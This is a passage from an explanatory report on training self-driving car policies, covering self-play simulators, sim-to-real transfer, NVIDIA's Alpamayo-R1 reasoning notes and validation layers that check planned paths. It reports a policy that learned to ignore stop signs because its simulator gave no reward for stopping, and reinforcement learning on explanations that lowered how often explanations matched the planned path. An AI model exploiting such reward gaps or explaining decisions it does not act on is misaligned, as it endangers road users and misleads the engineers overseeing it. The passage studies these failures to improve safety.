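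The simulator had no penalty for ignoring a stop sign, because the map of Tartu didn't distinguish stop signs from the more common give-way signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In another 24%, it gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14% it created a dangerous situation. The network trained in this simulator learned to ignore stop signs without any examples of human driving, because it got no reward for stopping at an empty junction. Tesla's network apparently learned a similar habit, rolling through stop signs, from human drivers.

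A school bus would present the same problem. A policy can learn through self-play to wait for one only if someone has already thought of the scenario, because the simulator must include the stop arm and the reward must penalise passing the bus while the arm is extended.

Moving a policy out of the simulator it was trained in is also difficult. The Tartu networks made no meaningful progress in CARLA until Sisask and colleagues randomly varied the steering and acceleration response by up to 10% during training. The difference between a simulated car and a real one may be larger than the difference between two simulators.

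More self-play doesn't necessarily help with unfamiliar drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that training policies for up to 100 billion steps was not enough to close the gap between their performance among copies of themselves and their performance among vehicles that followed a different traffic model. The paper presents GigaFlow's varied rewards as a good solution. These rewards give simulated drivers different priorities, so the policy meets both careful and reckless ones.

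*SPACeR* (2025) identifies departures from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on the road, because other drivers may not be able to predict what the car will do. Some researchers therefore add small amounts of recorded human driving, including Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes training a policy on simulated camera images and then adapting it to real ones.

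### Training on reasons as well as actions

A recording shows that a driver slowed down but not why. If a model also learns the reason, it might respond correctly to a scene it has never encountered, for example by working out that children could be crossing in front of a stopped bus.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a model to write a short explanation before planning a path. NVIDIA added notes to 700,000 video segments, linking the driver's actions to their visible causes. NVIDIA compared the model with one fine-tuned on the same segments without the notes.

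| Test | Paths only | Reasons and paths |
|---|---|---|
| Path error, ordinary scenes | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
| Path error, challenging scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Left the road, 75 challenging simulated scenes | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Came too close to another road user, same scenes | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between at-fault events, same scenes | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

The notes reduced path error by 5% on ordinary scenes and 13% on challenging ones. The model achieved about half of the improvement on challenging scenes when it learned only to name its manoeuvre, without giving a reason. NVIDIA measured error on the closest of six predicted paths, although a car can follow only one.

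The simulated results are less clear. The model left the road less often, but the difference in close encounters was about one scene in 75, and the distance between at-fault events hardly changed. Other road users replayed their recorded movements, as in the Waymo study.

NVIDIA got much smaller gains from adding more video. Increasing the training data from 500,000 segments to 2 million reduced path error by only 0.7%, although the number of training steps stayed the same.

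A model that explains its decisions well may still drive badly. Without rewards for consistency and safety, it might correctly explain that it should wait for a school bus and then drive on. When NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reward better explanations, the explanations' average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share that matched the planned path fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for consistency raised that share to 85%. Adding a safety reward to these two cut the rate of close encounters from 6.2% to 3.7%.

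The notes also explain what the recorded driver did, whether or not the driver was right. If a driver rolls through a stop sign, an annotator can write a plausible reason, such as an empty junction. A model trained on that note would learn both the mistake and the justification for it.

Liu and colleagues' simulations suggest that reasoning alone is not enough. Before fine-tuning, the collision rate on their rare events was 59% for Alpamayo-R1 and 61% for the newer Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA's *What are the best platforms for training a self-driving model* (2026) says that Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion parameters and the accompanying dataset includes 3 million reasoning notes, but gives no test results.

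Motional has released a similar dataset for other researchers. According to Kannan (2026) in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, it contains 20,000 clips of rare situations, 105 hours in total, selected from 10,000 hours of human driving. The clips include wrong-way drivers, emergency vehicles, animals and lane closures. They come with 247,000 notes, some of which describe what the driver could have done instead and how risky that would have been.

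Kannan gives no figures for how training on nuReasoning changes a car's driving. The dataset keeps only about 1% of the original hours, so its value depends on whether the clips that people and models chose include the situations that matter.

### Checks outside the policy

A developer can also limit the harm from a scenario the policy hasn't learned. Waymo uses a separate onboard AI system to check planned paths, which the company describes as an independent validation layer. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" against paths that break a physical limit or a traffic law, or risk a collision. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, trains its planner through self-play and has it propose several paths. A safety layer checks that they avoid collisions and meet other basic constraints before the truck follows one.

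If none of the proposed paths is safe, the car needs a fallback manoeuvre, such as slowing down, stopping in its lane or pulling over. It can do this without understanding the situation. A car that doesn't recognise a parade can still detect that the road ahead is blocked and stop.

How much a validation layer helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the policy. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous path in one of every 100 encounters with some scenario, and the layer misses one dangerous path in ten. If their failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in 1,000 encounters. If both rely on the same camera software and that software fails to detect the stop arm, the layer may miss every dangerous path, leaving the rate at one in 100.

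A layer that enforces traffic laws can also block a correct exception. If the policy has learned to cross a red light to let an ambulance through, a strict check would keep the car at the line. As with filters for traffic violations, engineers have to think of the exceptions in advance or have the layer identify them, and a layer trained to do so may also lack examples.

Stopping is usually a good response on a quiet street but dangerous on a railway crossing or in a fast freeway lane. During the San Francisco power cut, stopping may have been reasonable for each Waymo car, but together the stopped cars blocked the streets.

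When the validation layer blocks a path, the policy doesn't change and will propose the same path the next time. But the developer can save each blocked path as a possible training example. A block would trigger data collection even when the car never brakes hard and no passenger complains, but this method would miss cases in which the policy and the validation layer are both wrong.
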